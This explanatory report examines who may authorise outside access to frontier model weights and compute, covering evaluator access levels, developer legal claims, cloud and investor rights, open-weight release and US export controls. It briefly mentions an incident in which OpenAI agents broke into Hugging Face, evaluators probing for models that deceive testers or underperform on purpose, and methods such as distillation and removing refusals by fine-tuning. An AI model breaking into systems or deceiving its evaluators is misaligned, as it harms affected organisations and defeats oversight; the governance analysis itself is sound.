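# Who may authorise outside access to frontier model weights or compute

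## What it means to authorise outside access

Outside access to an AI model is any use of the model, or of the computing power that trains it, by a party other than the developer or owner. A student typing a question into a chat window has outside access, and so does an army that runs the whole model on its own servers. For frontier models, the most capable of their day, a few companies hold nearly everything an outsider could want. Evaluators, customers, armies, litigants and foreign governments all ask for some of it, and each needs an authorising party, a person or body whose decision is the basis for the access. Who that party is depends on what the outsider wants to do and what kind of act the authorisation is.

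Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, then repeatedly multiplies them by its weights and adds the results to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over an enormous quantity of text, until the predictions improve. The trained weights hold most of what the developer paid for, and they are easy to copy. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge and can train it further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

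Training compute means the chips, data centres and running time used to train a model or train it further. An outsider with compute but no weights can try to build its own model, while one with weights but little compute can at best run the model and make small changes. Controlling compute also differs from controlling weights, chiefly because the owner of a data centre can switch the compute off. Some requests need both, since training an existing model further takes compute as well as its weights.

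### From queries to a full copy

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks an access decision into which part of the model is on offer, what outsiders may do with it, and which group may do it. The second matters most for authorisation, because it largely determines whether anyone can revoke the access.

In the shallowest form of access, an outsider sends text through a chat page or a programming interface (an API) and reads the reply, while the model stays on machines that the developer owns or rents. The developer can end this access by disabling the account, but it cannot recall the replies. A rival that collects enough replies can train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. OpenAI stated in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party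 Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence institute RUSI, lists the case under model theft, although the allegation involved abuse of the interface rather than a break-in.

Querying a model with its safeguards off looks the same from the outside as querying it normally. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. An evaluator may get a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse, or may have the classifiers switched off. The replies then show what the model can do, which a tester needs to see to judge whether it could help someone make biological weapons. A dishonest tester could use the same version for a cyberattack. The developer can withdraw this access as easily as ordinary query access, but the tester will still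 know which questions produce dangerous answers.

Fine-tuning lets an outsider change a model without seeing its weights. The outsider uploads examples it has chosen, the developer's servers adjust a copy of the weights to fit them, and the outsider queries the result. Evaluators want this because a little training can draw out abilities that no prompt reveals. Hurel and colleagues class fine-tuning as write access to a model's internals, which they rate the riskiest of the forms of access they compare. A hidden flaw in the weights would affect everyone who later used that copy, whereas the effect of a trick prompt ends with the session. Their ratings draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and they describe them as indicative. A developer can keep the altered copy in a sealed environment and delete it afterwards, but the outsider still has its dataset and could try the same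 training on any other copy it obtained.

An outsider can also inspect the model's internals while the model stays on the developer's machines. They might read activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing a reply, or gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to make a given reply more likely. An evaluator can use these to look for signs that a model is deceiving its testers or underperforming on purpose. The developer can end this access by closing the connection or the room, but what the outsider has already learned may be more valuable than what they could learn from queries. Researchers have worked out hidden architectural details of commercial models from log-probabilities alone, the scores a model gives to each candidate fragment of text, and richer access could in principle let someone recover some of the weights. Revoking access may therefore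 come too late to prevent the loss of this information.

Someone with a full copy can do all of this without asking anyone again, and can pass the copy on. A contract may oblige the recipient to delete the file, but the developer cannot delete it, so an objection is only useful before delivery. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Kembery and colleagues note that nobody can retract weights once the public can download them, so one bad decision in one country creates a permanent risk everywhere.

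Someone also has to revoke access when it is meant to end. Hurel and colleagues describe "access persistence", where an outsider's login keeps working after the agreed period. They find it hardest to detect and undo when the outsider has access to the computing infrastructure itself. They recommend credentials that expire automatically, backed by expiry clauses in the contract and a checklist for closing accounts.

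### The evaluator access levels

Developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code leaves largely undefined. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to define it. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to work. In the table, each level includes the one above it, and a loss function is the formula that defines an error during training.

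| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query the model, also with safeguards off; read its reasoning traces; query versions from earlier in training | System prompt, list of safety measures, dual-use topics in the training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune on custom data; see log-probabilities and classifier responses | Detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
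| AL3, white-box | Read and change activations; use gradients; fine-tune with a custom loss function | Full internal test reports, breakdown of training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

The levels measure how much of the model an evaluator can see and change, not how much harm the evaluator could do. Querying a model with its safeguards off falls under AL1, the lowest level, despite the obvious scope for misuse. None of the levels covers giving the evaluator a full copy of the model. Even at AL3, Charnock and colleagues note, an evaluator can work through an API or on site while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

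In practice, access has been more uneven than the levels suggest. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights are not released. That may be changing. On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that it would bring four outside organisations into the company, including Goodfire, which is to analyse model internals. However, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

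Some access is hard to place on the scale. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. This gives METR a great deal of information about the company but excludes the architecture, where AL3 access would be deepest.

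The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI had already given outside testers early versions of GPT-5, as described in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. An evaluator with modest access to an early version may learn something that white-box access to the final version would reveal too late.

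The labels also vary in meaning between papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, removes fine-tuning and helpful-only models from the access levels and puts them in a separate "outside-the-box" category, along with source code and training data. Hurel and colleagues borrow the AL1 to AL3 labels but move raw reasoning traces up to AL2. Two parties could therefore sign an agreement for "AL1 access" and later disagree about whether the evaluator may read the model's reasoning. An authorisation that lists each permitted operation avoids this.

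### Control, legal power and legitimacy

The question of who may authorise access can be about at least three things: de facto control, legal power or legitimacy. De facto control is the practical ability to give or withhold access, whatever the law says. Legal power is an ability, conferred by law, to change by a decision what others may or must do. Legitimacy is the right to make the decision, which is different from being able to make it or deciding well. When a company buys a subscription from a developer, the same party has all three. The hard cases are those in which no single party does.

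An evaluator whose contract ended in June but whose login still works in August has control, because it can let a colleague in. The contract gives it no legal power to do so, and it is hard to think of any view on which it has the right. The person who put LLaMA on BitTorrent also had only the ability to give others access, and gave it to far more people.

An example of legal power alone would be a minister in a military government that has just taken over a country by force. The government decrees that the minister may order any AI company that sells there to hand over its weights. The country's courts enforce decrees, so the minister has legal power. But the minister has no control, because the weights are on another continent and the company would leave the market rather than comply. Few people outside the regime would grant that it has the right to decide.

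Legitimacy can also exist on its own, though the example depends on which theory of legitimacy one accepts. Suppose a dangerous model would put the people of one region at particular risk, and an assembly drawn by lot from those people hears evidence from all sides and decides that independent biologists should test it. On a theory that ties the right to decide to fair representation of those affected, the assembly may well have that right, even though it has no legal power to authorise the test and no means of giving the biologists access.

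Most of the argument over embedded evaluators in late 2026 has been about control. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed to employee-like access for outside assessors, but his pledge left OpenAI in control of that access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the November terms let OpenAI approve the members of the research teams in many cases, choose which staff they speak to, and withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz, who welcomed the programme, also concluded that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

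A developer can give up legal power over an outside evaluator's findings and still control the evaluator's access. According to Reuters, Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents and can require only narrowly defined redactions. Anthropic could presumably still switch off METR's accounts at any time. If it did so to block a finding, METR could complain under the agreement but could not restore its own access.

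### Granting, permitting, forbidding and compelling

Authorisation also covers four different acts. A party grants access by supplying it, whether by issuing the login, opening the room or sending the file. It permits access by lifting a legal obstacle or saying that it has no objection. It forbids access by vetoing it, which stops another party from granting access but gives no power to grant it. It compels access by ordering the holder to provide it, whether or not the holder wants to.

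Only a grant produces access by itself. A permission, a veto or an order depends on the cooperation of whoever holds the weights or runs the machines. A government may license a transfer that the developer then declines to make, and a court may order a disclosure from a company it cannot compel. Governments and courts therefore care a good deal about where a developer has its offices, staff and servers.

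The table shows the usual pattern. In the table, an "is-informed letter" is one in which the US Commerce Department tells one company that specific exports need a licence.

| Party | Usual act | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Grants | Contract, account, on-site pass |
| Company that hosts the servers | Grants use of compute | Service contract |
| Developer's own government | Permits or forbids; sometimes compels | Export licence, is-informed letter, statutory order |
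| Court | Compels or forbids | Disclosure order, injunction |
| Another state | Forbids or compels within its territory; elsewhere asks | Market rules, diplomatic request |
| Evaluator or customer | None; asks and accepts terms | Application, contract |

One body can appear in more than one row. A defence ministry that buys a subscription is a customer and gets the access the developer grants. If the same ministry invokes a statute to demand the model, it is compelling access.

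Political pressure is harder to classify. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI has tied its own programme to the same accord. ITPro, in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, took this to mean that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. That may be true, but a company that can legally refuse access is still the one granting it. If it grants less than people expected, nobody can take it to court on the basis of a pledge alone.

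### An allied safety institute asks to fine-tune a US model

Suppose the government safety institute of a country allied with the United States wants to fine-tune an American developer's newest model. It wants to know whether further training on a few thousand biology papers would bring out help with pathogens that ordinary questions do not. The developer does not own the data centre. The model runs in the United States on the servers of a cloud company. The institute needs agreement from several directions:

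- The developer grants the access. It has control of the weights and, as their owner, the legal power to license their use. Its agreement would take the form of a contract or a memorandum of understanding that sets the permitted operations, the end date and the fate of the altered copy.
- The cloud company agrees to the use of its machines. Its service contract with the developer may already allow outside users, in which case nobody needs to ask. If the contract excludes foreign state bodies, the developer has to renegotiate. The cloud company has no power to license the model, but it can stop the job.
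- The US government permits the access, if the law requires a permission. Where an export rule or an is-informed letter covers the transaction, the developer needs a licence. Where neither does, official silence is enough. If the institute's staff travel to California and work at the developer's office, a further question arises, since US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export (a "deemed export").
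- The allied government authorises its own institute. A public body can do only what its mandate allows, and a promise of secrecy to an American company may conflict with a disclosure law at home.

These agreements serve different purposes, and the consequences depend on which one is missing. If the institute has a US licence but not the developer's consent, it cannot get access. If the developer consents but there is no licence where the law requires one, the fine-tuning still works, but the developer has broken the law. The people who would be harmed by a leaked pathogen recipe are represented in these agreements only through their governments, and theories of legitimacy differ on whether that is enough.

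Which parties must approve depends on how much access the institute requests. For plain queries, the institute could probably open an account like any other customer, and the cloud company would not know. If the institute wanted a full copy to run at home, the cloud company's role would end once the file had moved. The US government might then require retransfer consent, meaning that the institute could not pass the model to anyone else without its agreement.

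Withdrawing authorisation works the same way. If Washington revoked a licence halfway through the fine-tuning, the developer would be legally required to stop, but the connection would stay open until the developer or the cloud company closed it.

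## The developer's claim to decide

In the safety institute's case, nothing could start until the developer agreed. Developers tend to find it obvious that they should choose who uses a model they built. But a developer has firm control over its weights only while nobody else has a copy, and surprisingly little legal recourse once somebody does.

### What the developer holds in law

Most of a developer's power comes from plain possession. An outsider who wants to use the weights has to ask.

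Trade secret law also gives the developer a remedy against people who take the weights without permission. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its holder takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Chambers' guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), whose US chapter is by the law firm Sidley Austin, lists model weights among the information that may qualify. The protection can last indefinitely if the weights stay secret, but it gives no rights against a rival that trains a similar model independently.

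Contracts cover the people a developer lets in. Customers accept terms of use and evaluators sign agreements, and either can lose access for a breach. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had gone to court for damages or an injunction over such a breach. Developers had suspended accounts, as OpenAI did with the maker of a bot for the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that courts would enforce many of the terms, partly because federal copyright law can override state contract claims that recreate copyright-like control over material nobody owns.

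Copyright would give the developer more control than a contract, since it also binds people who never signed one. But US copyright requires a human author, and an automated process produces the weights. Henderson and Lemley add that weights are probably functional, like a machine part, and copyright does not cover function. As of mid-2026, according to Chambers, no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights. Patents are an unlikely substitute, because patent law does not cover bare numbers. Copyright in weights is also doubtful in Europe. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* points out that a weight can only be expressed as a number, and under EU law an expression is not original if technical function dictates it.

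After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright owners demand the removal of copies from websites. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

| What the developer holds | Whom it works against | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Anyone without a copy | Somebody else gets a copy |
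| Trade secret | People who take or leak the weights improperly | The weights become public, or a rival trains its own model |
| Contract | The party that agreed to it | A third party gets the model, or a court rejects the terms |
| Copyright | Anyone who copies, if the right exists | No US decision has squarely established it |

### From making the weights to deciding who uses them

A developer could also claim a moral right to decide, which would not have to wait for copyright law. The argument has two premises:

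1. Whoever lawfully makes a thing and still holds it may decide who uses it.
2. The developer lawfully made the weights and still holds them.

It follows that the developer may decide who uses the weights.

The first premise is easy to accept for a car but harder for information. Henderson and Lemley describe two common instincts. People who think in terms of physical property assume a supplier can set conditions because it did not have to supply anything. Those who think in terms of information assume nobody controls what they don't own, just as a dictionary's publisher cannot forbid readers to use a word they found in it. Weights are a file, so a second user takes nothing away from the first, and one of the usual reasons for exclusive control does not apply.

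The developer can reply that nobody would pay for enormous training runs if anyone could take the resulting model. This is a decent argument for letting the developer charge for access and keep competitors out. It is a much weaker argument for letting the developer decide whether an allied government may test whether the model can help with pathogens, since such a test would lose it few sales.

The training data makes the word "lawfully" in the second premise harder to defend. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court in California held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which copyright law permits without the authors' consent. The court also held that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion. As Chambers notes, the leading decisions so far come from district courts, and each depends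 on its own record.

It is also unclear whether a model itself contains the books. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that the US Copyright Act does not settle whether weights are a copy of the works in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that the amount memorised varies a lot by model and by book. If a court decided that a model was an unlawful copy, it might forbid distribution or even order copies destroyed.

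Even that outcome would leave authors with money or a veto, neither of which would let them admit an evaluator. The developer might argue that it owns the model outright once it pays what it owes, as a builder who used someone else's timber owes for the timber and keeps the house. This argument is stronger against a publisher with a settled claim than against the millions of people whose writing was used for training without anyone asking them.

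A bigger problem for the argument is that outside access could harm people who never agreed to the risk. The owner of a quarry may decide who visits, but that does not entitle it to hand out dynamite. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model family, is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the organisations it has given access, a major attack on the organisation's code could affect more than 100 million people. If Anthropic gave access to the wrong user, many of the same people might be harmed.

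Developers can answer that they know the model best and can act fastest, and that nobody can ask 100 million people for permission. These points may all be true, but they are evidence that the developer would decide well, and the harm objection is about whether it has the right to decide. That objection is also stronger against granting access than against refusing it. But refusing access also harms people, and Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, point to delayed safety research, lost uses and a more unequal distribution of power over advanced AI.

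Developers also have a commercial interest in the decision. Kembery and Reed observe that one form of access may bring in more paying customers even though it also helps malicious ones. A developer may also want less access than the public needs, especially after something has gone wrong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

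A developer's commercial interest is a strong reason not to let it set the terms on which others investigate it. But that interest does not by itself disqualify the developer from deciding who gets access. It also gives the company a reason to guard the weights well, and the other possible decision-makers have interests too. A government may want a military advantage, and an evaluator may want to be invited back.

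The argument for letting the developer decide works well for ordinary customers using a model with its safeguards on, and fairly well for refusals of access. It gets weaker as access becomes more dangerous to outsiders or harder to withdraw.

### Who decides inside the company

Within a company, different people can hold formal authority over access and practical control of it. An engineer who can create accounts controls some access in practice, but the power to sign an agreement with a foreign institute probably belongs to an executive to whom the board has delegated it.

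OpenAI has a nonprofit at the top. When the company restructured in 2025, its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit's board was to keep control, according to Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025). The nonprofit took a 26% stake, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Because this is a minority stake, the nonprofit's control depends on its power to appoint the company's directors. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors without holding an ordinary investor's stake.

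Neither the foundation nor the trust is set up to answer individual access requests. Either can replace directors who make bad decisions, but by then an outsider may already have the weights. It would make sense for the board to approve irreversible decisions beforehand.

Meta's public account of how it decides has relied on statements by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Kembery and Reed quote him as saying that if a model changed qualitatively and "it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't". They found no statement from Meta about how it would make that judgement in practice.

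### What investors and cloud hosts acquire

A developer needs money and compute, and it may give up some of its power to decide in return. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft are the clearest example. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud, kept exclusivity over the API. Both were to last until an expert panel verified that artificial general intelligence had arrived. As an exception, OpenAI could now serve US national security customers through any cloud.

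This gave Microsoft something close to a veto. A commercial customer could not get OpenAI's API on Amazon's servers, even if OpenAI was willing to provide it. OpenAI also announced that it was "now able" to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which suggests that the earlier contract had restricted such releases. The announcement did not define the criteria.

The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. By then, Quartz (2026) noted, the press had reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI over a $50 billion cloud agreement. In the amended agreement, as Microsoft (2026) set it out:

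- OpenAI may serve all its products through any cloud provider.
- Its products still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need.
- Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

Most of the veto is gone, but the licence remains. The October terms expressly preserved Microsoft's rights in model weights, architecture and fine-tuning code. The April announcement is less detailed, but those rights presumably continue under the licence. A customer that OpenAI turned away might therefore try Microsoft. The published terms don't settle whether OpenAI could stop Microsoft from agreeing, or whether Microsoft could offer more than ordinary query access. An institute that wanted to be sure that someone couldn't get access to a model would have to ask both companies.

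Microsoft's shareholding matters less for access. It had fallen to 24% by September 2026, from about 27% after the restructuring, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Shares bring votes and a financial interest, but they don't give Microsoft access to OpenAI's systems. Microsoft still has good reason to favour wide paid access, because it took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in one quarter.

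### How developers have chosen recipients

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented case of a developer choosing who may use a restricted model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it announced about 150 more, bringing the total to around 200. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. 9to5Mac (2026) relayed a report that Samsung and NATO were among the new organisations.

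The common criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. This is a reasonable way to choose defenders, but Anthropic both wrote the criterion and applied it. Two of the organisations it chose, Amazon and Google, invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. They would probably qualify anyway, because so much of the world runs on their software, but an outsider cannot tell from the list how much the business relationship mattered.

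CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, based on Anthropic's survey of a limited number of them. This is good evidence that early access helped defenders, but it can't show whether a different set of recipients would have found more.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals, in a programme with three tiers:

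- The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malware, and individual researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities can apply.
- The Red Team tier adds authorised attempts to break into systems, and only organisations can apply.
- The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and covers tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

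OpenAI has comparable programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, which give security specialists wider use of its models than the general public gets.

Public authorities are not guaranteed a place in such a scheme. Anthropic proposed access for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in late May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of that access, complicated by White House restrictions on foreign access. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

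Evaluators pose a different problem, because a developer that selects them is choosing its own examiners. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outside evaluators, and the results for METR and Apollo Research are described above. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who see a lot with a larger group of auditors who are more independent but see less. Their experiments give some idea of what the second group would miss. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could use and how far it could see into a model.

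Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting that a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different input. The classifiers were small ones built for the experiment, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. If they do, a developer that keeps its internals closed could give some auditors more queries instead, but that would not be enough for auditors who suspect it of tampering with the evidence.

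Six companies signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The Accord is voluntary, unlike the audits that some laws now require.

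The White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and would "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. Each company hires its own auditor, and the four layers don't specify how much of a model the auditor may see. An auditor could check that a monitoring system works without querying a model with its safeguards off. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns. A shared list of approved evaluators might well raise the same concerns.

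### Responsible access policies

Kembery and Reed considered companies' access decisions ad hoc, opaque and poorly supported by evidence. For example, OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define "trusted party". Kembery and Reed proposed that each developer publish a "responsible access policy", a procedure it commits to before requests arrive.

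The policy centres on a grid. Its rows are groups of users: governments and their safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. Its columns are forms of access, from a chat page through two kinds of API to downloadable weights. For each cell, the developer would test what the model can do under that form of access and assess that group's skill, time and resources. The developer would record in the cell whether the evidence favours access, counts against it or leaves the question open.

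A company that adopted such a policy would commit itself to several things:

- It would offer no new form of access without a safety case, meaning a documented argument that the access is safe enough.
- It would state beforehand which findings would lead it to widen or withdraw a group's access.
- It would identify who is accountable for each decision.
- It would review its decisions as models and uses change, and publish at least a summary of the procedure.

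If ENISA had asked for access to Mythos under a policy like this, it could have looked up the row for public authorities, seen which tests and security measures were required for fine-tuning access, and objected if Anthropic added a condition halfway through. But it could not have forced Anthropic to grant access. The proposal makes a company's decisions more predictable and easier to criticise, but leaves the company free to amend the policy when it becomes inconvenient. A firmer commitment would require a contract with the recipient or a law.

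Kembery and Reed also warn that vague policies could reduce support for legislation without improving the decisions. They therefore want definitions clear enough for an outside watchdog to notice a breach. This seems like the right test. A watchdog would struggle to identify a breach of "Trusted organisations may receive appropriate access", but could identify one if the rule were that nobody outside the company may download the weights until a named committee approves.

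### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its weights grants access to everyone, permanently. It ends the trade secret and can no longer control access through possession. Its remaining means of control is the licence attached to the download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that widely used open-source licences are at their core copyright licences. They therefore depend on copyright, the right that developers are least likely to have. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military users allegedly adopted although the licence prohibited it.

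The case for publishing model weights is substantial. Researchers can study a model without asking its maker, small companies can build on it cheaply, and no single firm decides who may use it. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by a US Commerce Department agency, lists slower safety research among the drawbacks of restriction. It also notes that risks would persist if other countries kept publishing. However, the developer cannot withdraw access if someone later finds a dangerous ability or trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

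Under the ownership argument, a single developer may publish its model's weights, since owners may give things away. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can therefore freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release, in which case the cautious company's refusal protects nobody. Suppose ten developers each have a model that is in fact too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Developers who use the same tests would make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, though never below 5%.

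A rule that every developer must agree would be too strict, because one company could block a harmless release by a competitor. A better test is how much a new model adds to what people can already download. If equally capable weights are already public, another release changes little and the developer's own decision should normally be enough. If the model would be the first to give real help with a biological weapon, the developer is taking a permanent risk on behalf of everyone, and having paid for the training does not entitle it to do that alone. Size is a poor proxy for the risk a model adds. NTIA observes that people have made sexual abuse imagery with models well below the 10 billion parameters, or weights, at which the US definition of a dual-use model began.

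Some developers and advocacy groups claim that the First Amendment protects publication as speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) casts doubt on this claim for weights, because they instruct a machine and so resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program. It describes the training algorithms, which people write and discuss, as more likely to qualify. Even if the claim succeeded for weights, it would only limit the government's power to forbid publication, and the developer would still need a reason to think it should publish.

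Özcan and colleagues propose tying openness to demonstrated safety, and NTIA describes a staged release in which the developer widens access as it evaluates the risks. Both approaches keep the decision reversible for longer. A developer that runs a model behind an API for six months will learn a good deal about how people misuse it, but mostly with the safeguards in place. Before publishing the weights, it would also need to test what happens when someone removes those safeguards.

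## When a government decides who may receive a model

A developer that is willing to share a model may still need permission from its own government. The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips for years, and in June 2026 it applied the same kind of control to two AI models already in use. Their developer, Anthropic, switched both off worldwide. No court ruled on whether the government had the legal power to impose these controls, and the government has since influenced who gets new models mostly by asking developers.

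### How an export licence works as a veto

The US Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what needs a licence, for which countries and for which users. BIS grants or refuses the licences that exporters apply for, which lets Commerce block an export but not force a developer to make one. The regulations also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers to a new user within the same foreign country.

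Deemed exports, in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country, can also require a licence. For example, a company in California that shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer may be exporting it to Canada. An AI developer may therefore need a licence before some of its own staff can do their jobs.

BIS usually creates licence requirements by publishing a regulation, which applies to every exporter. It can also impose one on a single company by sending an is-informed letter. The law firm HSF Kramer describes these letters as an informal tool and notes that BIS sent some to the chip designer Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China. A letter is much faster than a regulation, but competitors can keep exporting similar products.

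The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 mainly restricted chips, but it also created a classification, 4E091, to control the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded weights that a developer had published. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this left most open-source development outside the controls. A developer could have needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to publish them online. The Trump administration later adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule.

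Even if the rule had been in force, it would have covered model weights but not API queries. So when officials became worried about foreign users in June 2026, they had no published rule that clearly applied.

### The order that disclaimed licensing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days the agencies were to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

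- ask the government whether a model under development would be covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to that section. Elsewhere in the order, Trump preserved each department's existing legal authority, including Commerce's authority over exports. He also ruled out any right that a company could enforce in court. Commerce could therefore demand a licence ten days later without contradicting the order, and Anthropic could not have relied on the disclaimer to sue.

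The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The scheme could also miss risks if a major developer declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find them.

### The letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing.

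On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement covered every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer puts the deadline at 90 minutes.

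The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American customers.

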